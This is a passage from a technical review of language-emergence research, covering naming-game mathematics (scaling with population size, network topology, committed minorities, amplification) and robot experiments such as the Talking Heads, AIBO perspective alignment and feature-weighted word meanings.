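Shearer's model is a more telling exception, because it also limits the number of forms. The sender keeps one urn per form, holding balls that each stand for a state, and goes through the forms in a fixed order. For each form, it draws a ball and uses the form if the ball matches the state it wants to convey. Otherwise it tries the next form, and if none matches it stays silent. Once nearly all the balls in the first form's urn stand for one state, the sender almost always skips that form when conveying other states. The receiver chooses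 acts in the same way. Both add balls after a success and never remove any. Shearer proves that the two always approach a perfect code, for any number of states and however unequal their frequencies. In simulations with five states, 99.1% of 10,000 runs had passed 99.9% accuracy after ten million rounds.

Agreement on a single name doesn't require forgetting either. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents raise each word's count to a power α before choosing a word. With α = 2, counts of 6, 3 and 1 become 36, 9 and 1, so the leading word's share rises from 60% to 78%. When any agent could meet any other, 100,000 agents quickly agreed on one of two words with squaring, but not without it. On a grid where agents spoke only to neighbours, the population settled into fixed patches with different words, even with squaring, until the simulation began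 to replace old agents with new ones.

Losing information therefore seems to correct a weak bias against ambiguity or habits that have set too early. Spike and colleagues came close to saying this in 2013, when they wrote that the biases in reinforcement and the obverter are not strong enough without some deletion. Their simulations show that deletion works well, and ten million rounds is a long run without it.

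### Showing, correcting or neither

In the common framework, every hearer gets some reliable information about what the speaker meant. Vogt and Coumans (2003), in *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development*, had child-rearing in mind when they included a game in which hearers get none. Many parents hold up an apple and name it, but in some communities adults hardly address children until the children already use a few words. Those children still learn their first words, though somewhat later.

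The three games differ in what the hearer can find out:

- In the observational game, the speaker shows the hearer the topic before naming it.
- In the guessing game, both agents see the same five meanings, the hearer guesses which one the speaker has named, and both then learn whether the guess was right and, if not, what the topic was.
- In the selfish game, the hearer sees the five meanings and hears the form, and that is all.

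In the first two games, agents give a new pair a weight of 0.01. Success changes a weight w to 0.9w + 0.1, and failure or a rival pair's success changes it to 0.9w. A new pair's weight rises to 0.11 after one success and 0.20 after two, and each further success adds less as the weight nears 1. The selfish game has no success to record, so agents count how often forms and meanings occur together, as in Andrew Smith's model.

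Agents built a shared lexicon better with either kind of help than with none. Agents playing the selfish game could still build one if they passed the lexicon down through generations. In this version, learners listen to adults for a fixed number of games and then replace them, and new learners arrive with empty lexicons. Only the first generation has to invent forms. Replacing agents probably helps for the same reason as in Spike and colleagues' simulations. Newcomers don't have the counts from the confused early period, which are hard to outweigh.

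Vogt had earlier run the games on small robots and found that the selfish game did no better than chance. Vogt and Coumans attribute this to the robots' world, which held only three or four objects. Nearly the same objects were in view whenever a form occurred, so the hearer could not work out which one it referred to.

The same earlier work found that success rose and stabilised sooner in the observational game, but that the guessing game produced far fewer synonyms and homonyms. The difference in homonyms may follow from the rules. In the observational game, the hearer already knows the topic, so an ambiguous form can't mislead it. The conversation succeeds and both agents strengthen the pair. In the guessing game, the same form can lead the hearer to choose the wrong object, and both agents then lower its weight.

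### Agreement without common knowledge

All the agents above learn from their own conversations, but in a small population those conversations give each agent a fair sample of everyone's habits. This makes it hard to test Lewis's claim that a convention rests on common knowledge. Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, points out that earlier simulations had only 5 to 30 agents, each of which could meet every other many times, so they could not test whether agents need knowledge beyond their own experience.

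Barr also had a psychological reason for doubting Lewis. In experiments by Boaz Keysar, Barr and others, listeners considered objects they knew the speaker could not see. If people often ignore what they and their partner both know, their successful conversations can't all depend on it.

Barr's agents had four meanings and four forms, which allow 24 one-to-one codes. In each round nearly every agent had one partner, and the speaker tried to convey all four meanings. Afterwards both learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Agents did not know who their partners were and had no concept of a community. Barr used populations of 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 agents and ran each setting 100 times.

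Barr tried two learning rules. In the first, each agent was a small neural network. After a success, it strengthened the link between the meaning and the form used, and weakened that meaning's links to other forms. After a failure, it did the opposite. With learning rates that Barr had tuned beforehand, every population agreed on one code. This took 92 rounds on average with 100 agents and 178 with 10,000. In 178 rounds, an agent in the larger population could have met at most 2% of the others. Across the range of learning rates Barr tried, only 28% of the combinations produced agreement even once in ten runs.

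Spike and colleagues contrast this slow growth with their own result, in which doubling the population doubled the time. But they count single conversations, while Barr counts rounds in which everyone talks. Counted in conversations, Barr's smaller population needed about 4,600, and the one with 100 times as many agents needed about 890,000, or 193 times as many. Kaplan's N log N formula predicts 200 times as many.

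The second rule, Stay–Switch, lets the researcher set exactly how much an agent remembers. An agent keeps its lexicon after a success, but after a failure it may swap the failed pair's form with that of its least successful pair. The swap is more likely the more often the failed pair has failed within the agent's memory. Populations of 100 agreed fastest when agents considered only the current interaction and the previous two. With memories of 500 or 1,000 interactions, they never agreed within the 10,000-round limit. Barr argues that old experience soon becomes misleading because the population keeps changing, which is close to Spike and colleagues' argument for losing information.

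Stay–Switch worked poorly in large populations, however. Populations of 500 agreed only with that same short memory, after 867 rounds on average, and larger ones never did. Barr then placed 1,000 agents on a plane and had them talk mostly to those nearby. When agents had about nine partners each, 85% of the Stay–Switch populations agreed within 1,000 rounds, compared with 44% when they had about 27. Populations of networks did better with more partners, as none agreed with three per agent but 40% did with 27. Where no single code spread to everyone, neighbouring agents still shared one, and the plane divided into dialects that resembled their neighbours.

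Barr does not deny that people know a good deal about what others in their community know, or that they use this knowledge. A sense of belonging to a community might even come from noticing shared habits, whereas Lewis's account would need that sense to come first. But the simulations do not address one part of Lewis's problem, because Barr's agents all start with the same four meanings and four forms and always know whether they have succeeded. They only have to find out which form goes with which meaning.

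## Mathematical results on the minimal naming game

Simulations show what happens only at the population sizes tested. To learn how memory and time depend on population size in general, physicists simplified the naming game until they could analyse it like a gas or a magnet, deriving the behaviour of the whole from that of single particles. Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues defined this simplified version, the minimal naming game, in their 2006 paper *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*.

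There is one object to name, and every agent starts with an empty lexicon. The program draws two agents at random for each interaction.

1. The speaker says one of its forms, picked at random, or invents one if it has none.
2. If the hearer already has the form, both agents delete every other form they know.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the form, it adds it, and nothing else changes.

The game leaves out weights, so a speaker cannot prefer its strongest form. It also rules out homonymy by assuming that no two agents ever invent the same form, so it needs only one object. It keeps the assumption that the hearer always finds out which object the speaker meant.

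### From many forms to one

In *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, Baronchelli (2017) describes simulations of 2,000 agents, with results averaged over 300 runs. The agents invent words, the words spread, and then the population suddenly reaches agreement.

At first, nearly every interaction pairs two agents that have no form, so it creates one new form, which both agents then hold. The population invents about 1,000 forms, or N/2, as in the weighted game. The last agent gets its first form after about 8,200 interactions on average.

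From then on, agents invent no new forms and only copy them from one another in failed interactions, so the number of different forms hardly changes while the total number of copies grows. Success is rare because two agents usually understand each other only if they have met before, and 2,000 agents make almost two million pairs. In simulations, the chance of success after t interactions was about 3t/N². After 20,000 interactions, each agent has taken part in 20 on average, but only about 1.5% of interactions succeed.

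Eventually agents share enough forms that successful interactions delete more copies than failed ones add. The total number of copies then falls, one form becomes much more common than the others, and communicative success jumps to 100%. Scaling down from a larger run, described below, suggests that the total peaks after about 55,000 interactions and the population agrees after about 115,000.

The last phase is abrupt because the feedback loop that Steels described is stronger here. After each success with the leading form, both agents delete its rivals from their lexicons. The number of interactions is proportional to N^1.25 for the jump and to N^1.5 for the whole process, so the jump's share of the run halves when the population is 16 times larger. The exponent 1.25 comes from a scaling argument that relies on a value measured in simulations, and it fits the success curves of populations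 from 50 to 100,000 agents well.

Forms invented early are much more likely to win, even though no form is inherently better than another. For *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008), Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels simulated a population of 1,000 agents 100,000 times and recorded when the agents invented the winning form. A form's chance of winning fell exponentially with the time of its invention, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 150 interactions. At that rate, agents invent nine in ten winning forms in the first 350 interactions, although they keep inventing forms for about 3,700. The advantage of early invention was greater in larger populations.

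A short argument shows that the population always agrees in the end. From any state, one particular agent might speak twice in a row to each of the others and say the same form every time. After the first utterance the hearer knows the form, and after the second both agents know only that form. This takes 2(N − 1) interactions and has some probability p greater than zero. The chance that the population is still divided after k such stretches is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The argument gives no useful estimate of how long agreement takes, since p is extremely small for any population of interest.

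### How memory and time grow with the population

The number of forms an agent has to store at the peak follows from a simple balance. Suppose each agent knows k forms and N/2 forms are in circulation. If all forms are equally common, the hearer knows the speaker's form with probability k divided by N/2, or 2k/N. A failure adds one copy to the population's total. A success removes about 2k, because both agents delete nearly everything they have. At the peak, gains and losses cancel:

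1 ≈ (2k/N) × 2k, so k ≈ √N/2

Strictly, the left side should be 1 − 2k/N, the chance of failure, but this is close to 1 in a large population. For 10,000 agents, the formula gives 50 forms per agent.

That number is too high because the balance treats agents' lexicons as independent samples of the forms in circulation. Agents that have met share forms, so they succeed more often than the balance assumes. In a run with 10,000 agents, the total peaked after 620,000 interactions. The measured success rate, 3t/N², was then 1.9%, not the 1% that k = 50 implies. With one success every 54 interactions, the total holds steady only if agents know about 27 forms each. The number of forms per agent at the peak still grows as √N, since simulations of many sizes show the population's total growing as N^1.5.

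The time to agreement also grows as N^1.5. After the peak, every agent has to succeed at least once to drop its surplus forms. An interaction involves a given agent with a probability proportional to 1/N and succeeds with a probability of about 1/√N, so that agent takes about N × √N interactions to succeed. Waiting for the last agent to succeed adds a factor of log N, which is too small to see in the simulations.

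The 10,000 agents agreed after 1.3 million interactions. The table scales that run up to a population 100 times as large.

| | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Most forms per agent, on average | about 27 | about 270 |
| Interactions until agreement | 1.3 million | 1.3 billion |
| Interactions per agent | 260 | 2,600 |

These are typical values, and individual runs differ from them. For 100,000 agents the rule gives 41 million interactions, but one run that Baronchelli and colleagues show in detail ended at around 50 million. Knowing when the total peaked in a run is little help in predicting when that run will end.

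Mathematicians have proved only part of what these estimates suggest. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, measures time in units of N interactions, so each agent speaks once per unit on average. Foxall proves that the number of different forms stays close to N/2 until almost √N units have passed, so the population cannot agree in much less than N^1.5 interactions. Foxall also proves that once only two forms remain, agreement takes at most about 3.1 × ln N units, or 29 utterances per agent in a population of 10,000. The proof does not cover the collapse from about N/2 forms to a few, so it gives no upper bound on the total time.

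The fast finish depends on agents holding both forms at once. If they remembered only the last form they heard, as in Kaplan's first model, settling on one of the two forms would take about N units, or 10,000 utterances per agent instead of 29. According to Foxall, the difference arises because a majority in the minimal game maintains itself.

### Who can talk to whom

In the game described so far, any agent can meet any other. Physicists have also placed the agents on networks, where each talks only to its neighbours. The simplest networks are lattices, regular arrangements such as a line or a square grid.

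On a line, neighbours soon meet again and agree, so the population breaks up into stretches that each use one form. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, calculated that the boundary between two stretches stays thin. In 59% of cases the two groups touch directly, and in 34% a single agent that knows both forms stands between them. The boundary moves at random, with no tendency in either direction. When two boundaries meet, the stretch between them disappears, and the population agrees once a single stretch covers the line.

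On a line of 1,000 agents, the measured rate of drift implies that a randomly moving boundary between groups using different words takes about 23 million interactions to wander 100 places. If any agent can interact with any other, 1,000 agents should need only about 41,000 interactions to reach full agreement.

The length of a stretch grows as √(t/N). In a lattice with d dimensions, a single group covers the population when its length reaches N^(1/d), and solving for t gives the time to agreement:

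t ∝ N^(1 + 2/d)

On a low-dimensional lattice, the time N agents take to reach consensus grows as N^(1 + 2/d), where d is the number of dimensions. This gives N³ for a line and N² for a grid. Baronchelli's 2017 review has this formula in a table but prints N^(1 + 1/d) in the text, and *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) also gives N^(1 + 1/d). The formula with 2/d is correct. The original lattice paper derives it and checks it in simulations with two and three dimensions, and *Discontinuous phase transition in an open-ended Naming Game* (2014) also gives N² for the grid. The formula with 1/d would wrongly imply that agents on a grid reach consensus as fast as agents who mix freely.

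Real social networks are neither lattices nor freely mixed populations. In a small-world network, most links are local but a few shortcuts connect distant agents. Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues built one in *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks* by arranging agents in a ring and redirecting each link to a random agent with probability p. At first the population behaves as it would on a line. When groups that share a word grow to about 1/p agents long (100 for p = 0.01), they reach the shortcuts.

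The shortcuts slow the groups down at first, because a boundary tends to stick where an outside link keeps supplying one of the forms. But they also carry forms across the ring, and the population then agrees suddenly, much as it does with free mixing. The total time to agreement grew as N^(1.4 ± 0.1). With a tenth as many shortcuts, agreement took about 25 times as long.

The same exponent appears in random networks and in scale-free ones, where most agents have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. The table shows the effect of each arrangement when the population grows a hundredfold.

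| Arrangement | Interactions until agreement grow as | Increase for 100 times as many agents | Peak memory per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can meet everyone | N^1.5 | 1,000 times | grows as √N |
| Line | N³ | 1,000,000 times | stays the same |
| Square grid | N² | 10,000 times | stays the same |
| Small-world, random and scale-free networks | N^1.4 | 400 to 1,000 times | stays the same on average |

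Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues found in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* that the largest number of words an agent held at once was proportional to the square root of its number of neighbours. A hub with 400 neighbours therefore needed about ten times as much memory as an agent with four. The same rule fits populations where any agent can talk to any other, since each of the N agents then has N − 1 neighbours.

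On networks, the order in which the program picks the speaker and the hearer also matters. If it picks a speaker first and then one of its neighbours as the hearer, hubs mostly listen, because they have so many neighbours. They collect forms from all over the network but do little to promote any of them. When the program picked the hearer first, hubs spoke more and the population agreed much sooner, although it used more memory before agreeing. This suggests that the central agent in Bachwerk and Vogel's simulations would have helped the group agree more by speaking, though the two models have very different rules.

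Agents agreed faster but used more memory in networks with more links per agent. They took longer and used less memory in networks where an agent's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other. In some networks made of separate communities, agents went a long time without reaching consensus.

### Agents that sometimes keep the rivals

In the minimal game, two agents who communicate successfully delete every competing word from their memories. Baronchelli's review describes a 2007 variant in which they do so only with probability β, so the ordinary game is the case β = 1. Above a critical value of β, the population still reaches consensus. Just below it, two words survive indefinitely, and at lower values more than two do.

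The critical value follows from counting the outcomes of meetings when only two forms, A and B, remain. Call an agent decided if it knows one form and undecided if it knows both. When an agent with only A meets an agent with only B, each is equally likely to become undecided. When two undecided agents meet, they are equally likely to settle on A or on B. These meetings favour neither form, so the outcome depends on meetings between a decided and an undecided agent.

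Suppose the decided agent knows only A. Half the time it speaks and says A, and with probability β the undecided hearer drops B, which adds β/2 A-only agents on average. A quarter of the time the undecided agent speaks and says A, and with probability β it drops B itself, which adds β/4. In the remaining quarter the undecided agent says B, and the decided agent learns B and becomes undecided, which subtracts 1/4. The expected change in the number of A-only agents is therefore (3β − 1)/4.

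When an agent who knows only one form meets an agent who knows both, the first agent's form gains decided agents on average if β is above 1/3 and loses them if β is below 1/3. The form with more decided agents takes part in more of these meetings, so its lead grows above 1/3 and shrinks below it. At β = 0.3, the population settles with about a quarter of the agents knowing only A, a quarter knowing only B and half knowing both. Nearly three quarters of interactions succeed, and neither form ever wins.

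The same count explains a result from a 2011 study by Baronchelli, which the review summarises. In that study, only one of the two agents deleted its competing words after a success. When only the hearer did so, the time to agreement grew with population size just as in the ordinary game, but agreement was much slower when only the speaker did.

| Who deletes after a success | Average gain for the decided agent's form | Value of β at which the gain is zero |
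|---|---|---|
| Both agents | (3β − 1)/4 | 1/3 |
| Only the hearer | (2β − 1)/4 | 1/2 |
| Only the speaker | (β − 1)/4 | 1 |

When only the speaker updates and always deletes competing forms, β = 1, which is exactly the critical value. The majority form then has no advantage on average, and the numbers of agents using each form drift until one wins by chance. When only the hearer updates, β = 1 is well above the critical value of 1/2.

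The hearer-only game needs no signal from hearer to speaker, so a speaker can address all its neighbours at once without waiting for replies. This made agreement faster. The game also fits Kaplan's simulation in which only hearers changed their weights. But the hearer must know which object the speaker is naming, and in a game with one object it always does. Baronchelli expects the result to depend on the absence of homonymy, and still regards feedback as a basic part of any language game.

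### A minority that never changes its word

If two populations that have each agreed on a different name are mixed, the larger population's name wins. The equations for two names in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* predict this for any difference in size, and chance can reverse the outcome only in small populations. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 agents, the smaller population's name became less likely to win as the number of agents grew.

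The outcome is different if some agents never change the form they use. In 2011, Jierui Xie and colleagues studied a population in which a committed minority always uses form A and everyone else starts with form B. The committed agents steadily turn B users into undecided agents, and undecided agents into A users. The population tips to A once about one agent in ten is committed.

If some agents are committed to A, the two-form equations have a sharp threshold. With 9% committed, the population settles with about 74% of agents knowing only the old name, B, 12% knowing both forms and 5% converted to A. With 10% committed, the equations have no such resting point, and everyone ends up saying A. A committed minority of 10% therefore wins in a large population, even though a flexible minority of 49% loses.

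This threshold applies when agents mix freely, there are only two forms, agents always delete their other forms after a success, and no equally stubborn agents oppose the committed ones. Pickering, Szymanski and Lim (2015), in *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities*, extended the analysis to populations in which the number of forms is proportional to the number of agents. The starting mixture mattered a great deal there, and consensus took longer when the agents' initial choices were more varied.

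### Which results carry over to weighted lexicons

Loetzsch's ten agents agreed even when their weights never changed. The minimal game extends this result to populations of any size, and Baronchelli and colleagues conclude that weights are "not crucial". A population with weights may still fail to agree, because weights can make agents keep competing words that the minimal game would delete.

A proof by Bart De Vylder and Karl Tuyls, also from 2006, comes closer to covering weighted agents because it rests on a general property of how agents respond to what they hear. Earlier mathematical work had usually assumed that agents hear infinitely many examples in each period of time, which removes chance from the model. De Vylder and Tuyls allowed finite samples. They assumed that agents amplify, meaning that each agent uses the name it hears most often even more often than it hears it. Under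 these conditions, they proved that the whole population comes to share one language. Kaplan's proportional speakers lacked this bias in favour of the leading form.

De Vylder's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a way to test an agent for this property. The agent listens for a long time to a population that uses form A in a fixed fraction p of its utterances. The agent's response, φ(p), is how often it then says A itself, as a fraction of its own utterances. The agent amplifies if φ(p) is greater than p whenever p is above one half, and less than p whenever p is below it.

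An agent that remembers the last three forms it heard and says the most common one has this response:

φ(p) = p²(3 − 2p)

If the population says A 60% of the time, the agent says it 65% of the time. A population of such agents would move towards 65%, and agents would respond to 65% by saying A about 72% of the time, then 80%, then 90%. If A starts below one half, its share falls to zero under the same formula. An agent that remembers only the last form, or the last two with ties broken at random, says A exactly as often as the population does (φ(p) = p), so nothing pushes the population towards agreement.

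De Vylder applied the amplification test to an agent that keeps a weight for each form. The agent adds 0.1 to the weight of each form it hears and subtracts a fixed amount from the weights of the others. It amplified with all four subtractions tried, from 0.02 to 0.2. This subtraction, called lateral inhibition, plays the role that deletion plays in the minimal game. But De Vylder found a different result in one setting of a weighted naming game in which both agents adjust their weights. When the hearer's increase was only 0.01, equal use of both names was stable. Consensus was also stable, so the outcome depended on where the population started. The thesis finds similar stable states that can prevent consensus in several published update rules.

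Loetzsch found that almost any step sizes worked, with trouble for rewards below 0.05. De Vylder's stable state without consensus lies in that same region. Loetzsch's finding is only limited reassurance, because a few runs can all reach consensus even when such a state exists.

Kaplan's weighted agents agreed in a time proportional to N log N, which in a large population is far less than the N^1.5 of the minimal game. Much of this gap probably comes from the number of competing forms rather than from the weights. Kaplan's agents drew their forms from a fixed stock of 100, while the minimal game starts with N/2. When Baronchelli and colleagues started the minimal game with only two forms, it also took a time proportional to N log N. A fair comparison would let weighted agents invent forms without limit and test them in populations of many thousands.

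None of these results applies when the hearer is unsure what a form means. Loetzsch's agents needed their weights in that case.

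## Robots and neural networks that form their own meanings

Loetzsch's hearers had to guess which property a word stood for, but the program gave every agent the same list of properties. A robot with a camera receives a grid of pixels and has to work out for itself where one object ends and the next begins, which qualities matter, and where "left" stops and "right" starts. Two robots looking at the same scene may reach different answers. Nevens and colleagues note that even the naming game needed more robust and fine-grained models when researchers moved it from a simulated world to a real one.

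Agents then have to settle on words and categories at the same time. An agent can't learn a word for a distinction it doesn't make, and it uses success in conversation to judge which distinctions to keep. Andrew Smith's agents also built their own categories, but they started from ready-made numerical features.

### The Talking Heads

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes an installation at an art exhibition in Antwerp in the summer of 1999, where two motorised cameras scanned a whiteboard covered with coloured shapes while synthetic voices exchanged made-up words. The cameras served as bodies that many agents shared. The agents were programs that travelled over the Internet between sites in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris and elsewhere, and two agents could talk only when they occupied the two cameras at the same site.

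The agents played a guessing game like the one that Vogt and Coumans simulated, but with real objects. The speaker aimed its camera at part of the board, and the hearer turned its own camera to the same spot. Each divided its picture into objects. The speaker chose one object as the topic and named a category that set it apart from the others. The hearer applied the word's meaning to its own picture and pointed to its guess by turning its camera. After a wrong guess, the speaker pointed to the topic, and the hearer stored the word with a category that would have singled out that object.

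The categories came from measurements such as horizontal position, area and redness, whose scales the agents halved repeatedly, as Andrew Smith's agents did.

Steels gives the example of a triangle that lies below a rectangle and to its left. The speaker calls it "lu", meaning "in the lower half". A hearer that learns the word from this scene may store it as "in the left half". As long as the lower objects are also on the left, every conversation succeeds and neither agent can discover the difference. A scene with several objects on the left and only one low down would reveal it. If the agents had first met a scene where only "left" fitted, "lu" might have come to mean "left" instead.

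The two cameras stood about a metre apart, and the difference in their views also sometimes led the agents to give the same word different meanings. In one conversation, the speaker coined "bagaxe" for the leftmost of three objects, meaning "far left". The object looked wider from the hearer's camera, so its size stood out more, and the hearer stored "bagaxe" as "large". In another, both agents already used "puxedu" for strongly green things. The speaker saw two objects, only one of them green, but the hearer's camera picked out a third, which was also green. For the hearer, the word didn't single out one object, so the conversation failed and the hearer added "wide" as a second meaning of "puxedu".

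The board also affected what the agents talked about. In a small test, two agents had five words for horizontal position after 100 interactions and none for width or height, because no scene had yet made those qualities stand out. The experimenters then put up shapes of different widths, and in interaction 126 a speaker invented "vaviwumu" for "wide".

At the start of the public run, agents mistook reflections on the whiteboard for objects, and a programming error kept hearers from registering where speakers pointed. Once Steels and Kaplan had fixed this, a lexicon formed quickly, though Steels reported to colleagues that "green" apparently meant red. He began teaching agents the French word "rouge" instead. Any visitor to the project's website could also teach agents words.

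Over four months, the agents played 400,000 interactions, and the population grew to just under 2,000. That is about 400 interactions per agent on average. They created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, or 16 words for every concept, but eight words accounted for about 80% of use:

| Meaning | Word | Meaning | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | gorewa | red | rouge |
| bottom | down | green | kazozo |
| left | wogglesplat | blue | wegirira |
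| right | sesubipu | light | empty |

Communicative success was mostly between 70% and 80% in the first 200,000 interactions, but it dropped sharply when a site had problems such as bad lighting. Every scene contained at least two objects, so guessing would have succeeded at most half the time.

Outside this core, the vocabulary kept changing, and most words were short-lived. "Wogglesplat" competed with dozens of other words before it prevailed, including "gauche" and "links", which visitors had taught their agents. "Bozopite" meant both "large" and "wide" until new scenes distinguished the two meanings and agents settled on "large". Some disagreements were never resolved. Different agents used "down" for a half, a quarter or an eighth of the vertical scale, and since anything in the smallest region is also in the larger ones, their conversations seldom revealed the difference.

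The run showed that a shared lexicon can form and survive despite bad lighting, crashes and a constant stream of newcomers. It is weaker evidence that agents invent words, since at least three of the eight most common words are English or French. There was also no comparison run without visitors, and Steels regrets that keeping the system running left too little time to collect and analyse data.

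### Whose left?

What is on the left for one walking robot may be on the right for another, which rarely happens with two cameras side by side. In *Perspective alignment in spatial language*, Steels and Loetzsch used two AIBOs, Sony's dog-like robots, which walked around until each could see both an orange ball and the other robot. An experimenter then pushed the ball with a stick, and the speaker described its movement in a way that distinguished it from earlier ones. The agents had to form their own categories, such as "ends on the right" or "gets closer", from twelve measurements of the ball's path.

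Steels and Loetzsch varied what the agents could see and work out, and ran each version ten times for 5,000 interactions.

| What the agents could do | Communicative success |
|---|---|
| Both saw the ball through the same robot's camera | 90% |
| Each used its own camera and ignored the other's viewpoint | under 10% |
| Each used its own camera and could work out the other's view | 90% |

The second version fails because a ball that rolls to one robot's left may roll to the other's right, or straight towards it, depending on where they stand. Hearers therefore attach a different meaning to the same word almost every time they hear it. In the third version, an agent locates its partner and calculates what the scene looks like from the partner's position. The hearer then interprets each description from both viewpoints and keeps the interpretation that makes sense.

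This takes extra calculation, which a word for the viewpoint can save. Steels and Loetzsch made the viewpoint part of the meaning that speakers had to express, and changed nothing else. The usual rules for invention then produced words for it. Part of one agent's lexicon after 4,412 interactions looked like this:

| Form | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| patide | 1.00 | moves to the right |
| lipome | 1.00 | gets closer |
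| remibu | 1.00 | from the other agent's viewpoint |
| votozu | 0.95 | from the speaker's own viewpoint |
| fupowi | 0.50 | ends on the right (measured by sideways distance) |
| naxopo | 0.25 | ends on the right (measured by angle) |
| bikagi | 0.20 | moves backward, from the other agent's viewpoint |

In one interaction, an agent said "fupowi votozu", or "ends on the right, as I see it". It could also have said that the ball moved forward from the hearer's viewpoint, but that description scored slightly lower. The word "bikagi" combines a movement and a viewpoint, as "come" and "go" do in English. Hearers with such words had to make far fewer extra calculations. The agents succeeded slightly less often after 5,000 interactions because they had more to agree on, but they caught up in longer runs.

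The 90% success rate overstates how well the agents' meanings matched. An interaction succeeded if the hearer knew the words and found the description true of the latest movement but not of the earlier ones. The hearer didn't point to anything. In one conversation the speaker said "ganagu" to mean "ends on the right", the hearer understood "moves to the right", and the program counted a success. The comparison between the versions still holds, because all of them used the same test.

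### A weight for every feature

In the experiments with cameras and AIBOs, a word usually stood for a single category, and agents stored each rival meaning as a separate word-meaning pair with its own weight. Many human words combine several qualities, as "banana" combines yellow, curved and edible. If a word can mean any combination of features, a hearer who sees an object with ten features has 1,023 possible meanings to consider. With 60 features there are more than 10¹⁸, far too many to store as separate pairs.

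Wellens, Loetzsch and Steels (2008), in *Flexible Word Meaning in Embodied Agents*, gave up listing the candidates. An agent keeps one entry per word, and that entry holds a weight for each feature. To choose or interpret a word, it calculates how similar the word's meaning is to each object in view:

similarity = (shared weight of word × shared weight of object − unshared weight of word × unshared weight of object) / (total weight of word × total weight of object)

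The result runs from −1, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when all their features match. Suppose, in a made-up example, that each object has three features, each with a weight of 1. An agent's word has weights of 0.5 for "red", 0.3 for "small" and 0.1 for "low". One object in view is red, small and tall, and another is blue, small and low. The word's similarity to the first is (0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 3), or 0.56. For the second it is (0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) / (0.9 × 3), or 0.11. The hearer points to the first object, correctly, and both agents adjust their weights. With an illustrative step of 0.1, this agent's entry changes as follows:

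| Feature | Weight before | Does the topic have it? | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | yes | 0.6 |
| small | 0.3 | yes | 0.4 |
| low | 0.1 | no | 0, so the agent deletes it |

The word's similarity to the red object is now 0.67, and its similarity to the blue one has dropped to −0.27. One conversation has made the word more general, since its meaning no longer includes height, and also more useful for distinguishing these two objects. After a failure, the hearer also adds any features of the topic that the words it heard did not yet express to those words' meanings, each with a very small weight, which makes the words more specific.

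The model has no lateral inhibition between words. Wellens and colleagues consider this an advantage, because "yellow" and "banana" can both describe the same object without competing. In earlier models with such competition, general words displaced specific ones because agents had more occasions to use the general ones.

Speakers also invent words more cautiously than in the naming game. A speaker first interprets its own utterance as a hearer would. If this leads it to the wrong object, it may invent a word, and it is more likely to do so the better that object fits the utterance. It gives the new word low weights for all the features that the rest of the utterance leaves out.

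Wellens and colleagues tested this with 25 agents and two QRIOs, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. They recorded what both robots saw in 150 scenes of two to four objects and replayed the recordings for 50,000 interactions. Agents understood each other more than 80% of the time after 10,000 interactions and 95% of the time at the end, with 25 to 30 words each.

The agents managed this while their lexicons were still very different. After 10,000 interactions, one agent linked "nuside" to three features and another linked it to nine. Both agents' meanings included roughly "high and uniformly yellow", which was enough in most scenes. The agents also relied less on measurements that differed between the two robots. The robots' colour readings nearly matched but their position estimates did not, so words ended up with higher weights for colour.

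Loetzsch's objection that learning across scenes takes far more encounters than children need applies less to this model. A newcomer that joined the settled population as a hearer understood 85% of new words correctly by the second time it heard them, and all of them by the tenth. But pointing helped it, and its world contained only ten physical objects.

Wellens and colleagues also asked whether the learning rule or the world determines how specific words become. Under this rule, the structure of the world does. Each word ended up with about one feature in simulated worlds where features occurred together at random, and with an average of 2.75 features where they came in regular clusters.

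### Concepts made of measurements

The QRIO agents still saw the world through fixed features, because the researchers had cut every scale into four equal parts in advance. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, let agents place the boundaries themselves. For each sensor, a concept contains a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight ω for how much that sensor matters. Together, μ and σ describe a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. If an object gives the reading xᵢ on sensor i, then:

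similarity = sum over all sensors of (ωᵢ / total of all ω) × e^(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

In one data set, which described wines, the agents came to use "zapose" for wines with about 12.3 grams of residual sugar per litre, which people might call medium sweet. The word's meaning had a spread of 1.4 grams, and all other sensors had a weight of zero. A wine with exactly the typical amount of sugar has a similarity of 1 to that meaning, a wine 1.4 grams sweeter has 0.37, and a wine 2.8 grams sweeter has 0.14.

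Each word also has an overall weight, as in the naming game. The speaker considers every word that fits the topic better than it fits any other object in view. It multiplies each word's margin of fit by the word's weight and says the word with the highest result. If no word fits the topic better than the other objects, the speaker invents one, using a random form from an unlimited supply and its own readings of the topic as the typical values.

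After a success, the word's weight rises by 0.1. Other words that would also have singled out the topic lose at most 0.02, and they lose less the more their concepts differ from the one used. A word for sweet wines therefore loses little weight when a word for strong ones succeeds, which resolves the problem with "yellow" and "banana" while keeping lateral inhibition. Both agents shift the word's typical values towards the topic's and raise the weights of the sensors that best separated the topic from the other objects.

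Botoko Ekila and colleagues had ten agents play a million interactions on each of three data sets, with three to ten objects in view, and then tested them on objects the agents had not encountered before. They measured agreement as the share of interactions in which the hearer would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

| Data | Sensors | Communicative success | Agreement | Words in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
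| Computer-generated pictures of geometric objects | 20 | 99.7% | 93.9% | 47 |
| Chemical analyses of wines | 11 | 99.7% | 88.7% | 53 |
| Credit card transactions | 28 | 99.7% | 87.7% | 51 |

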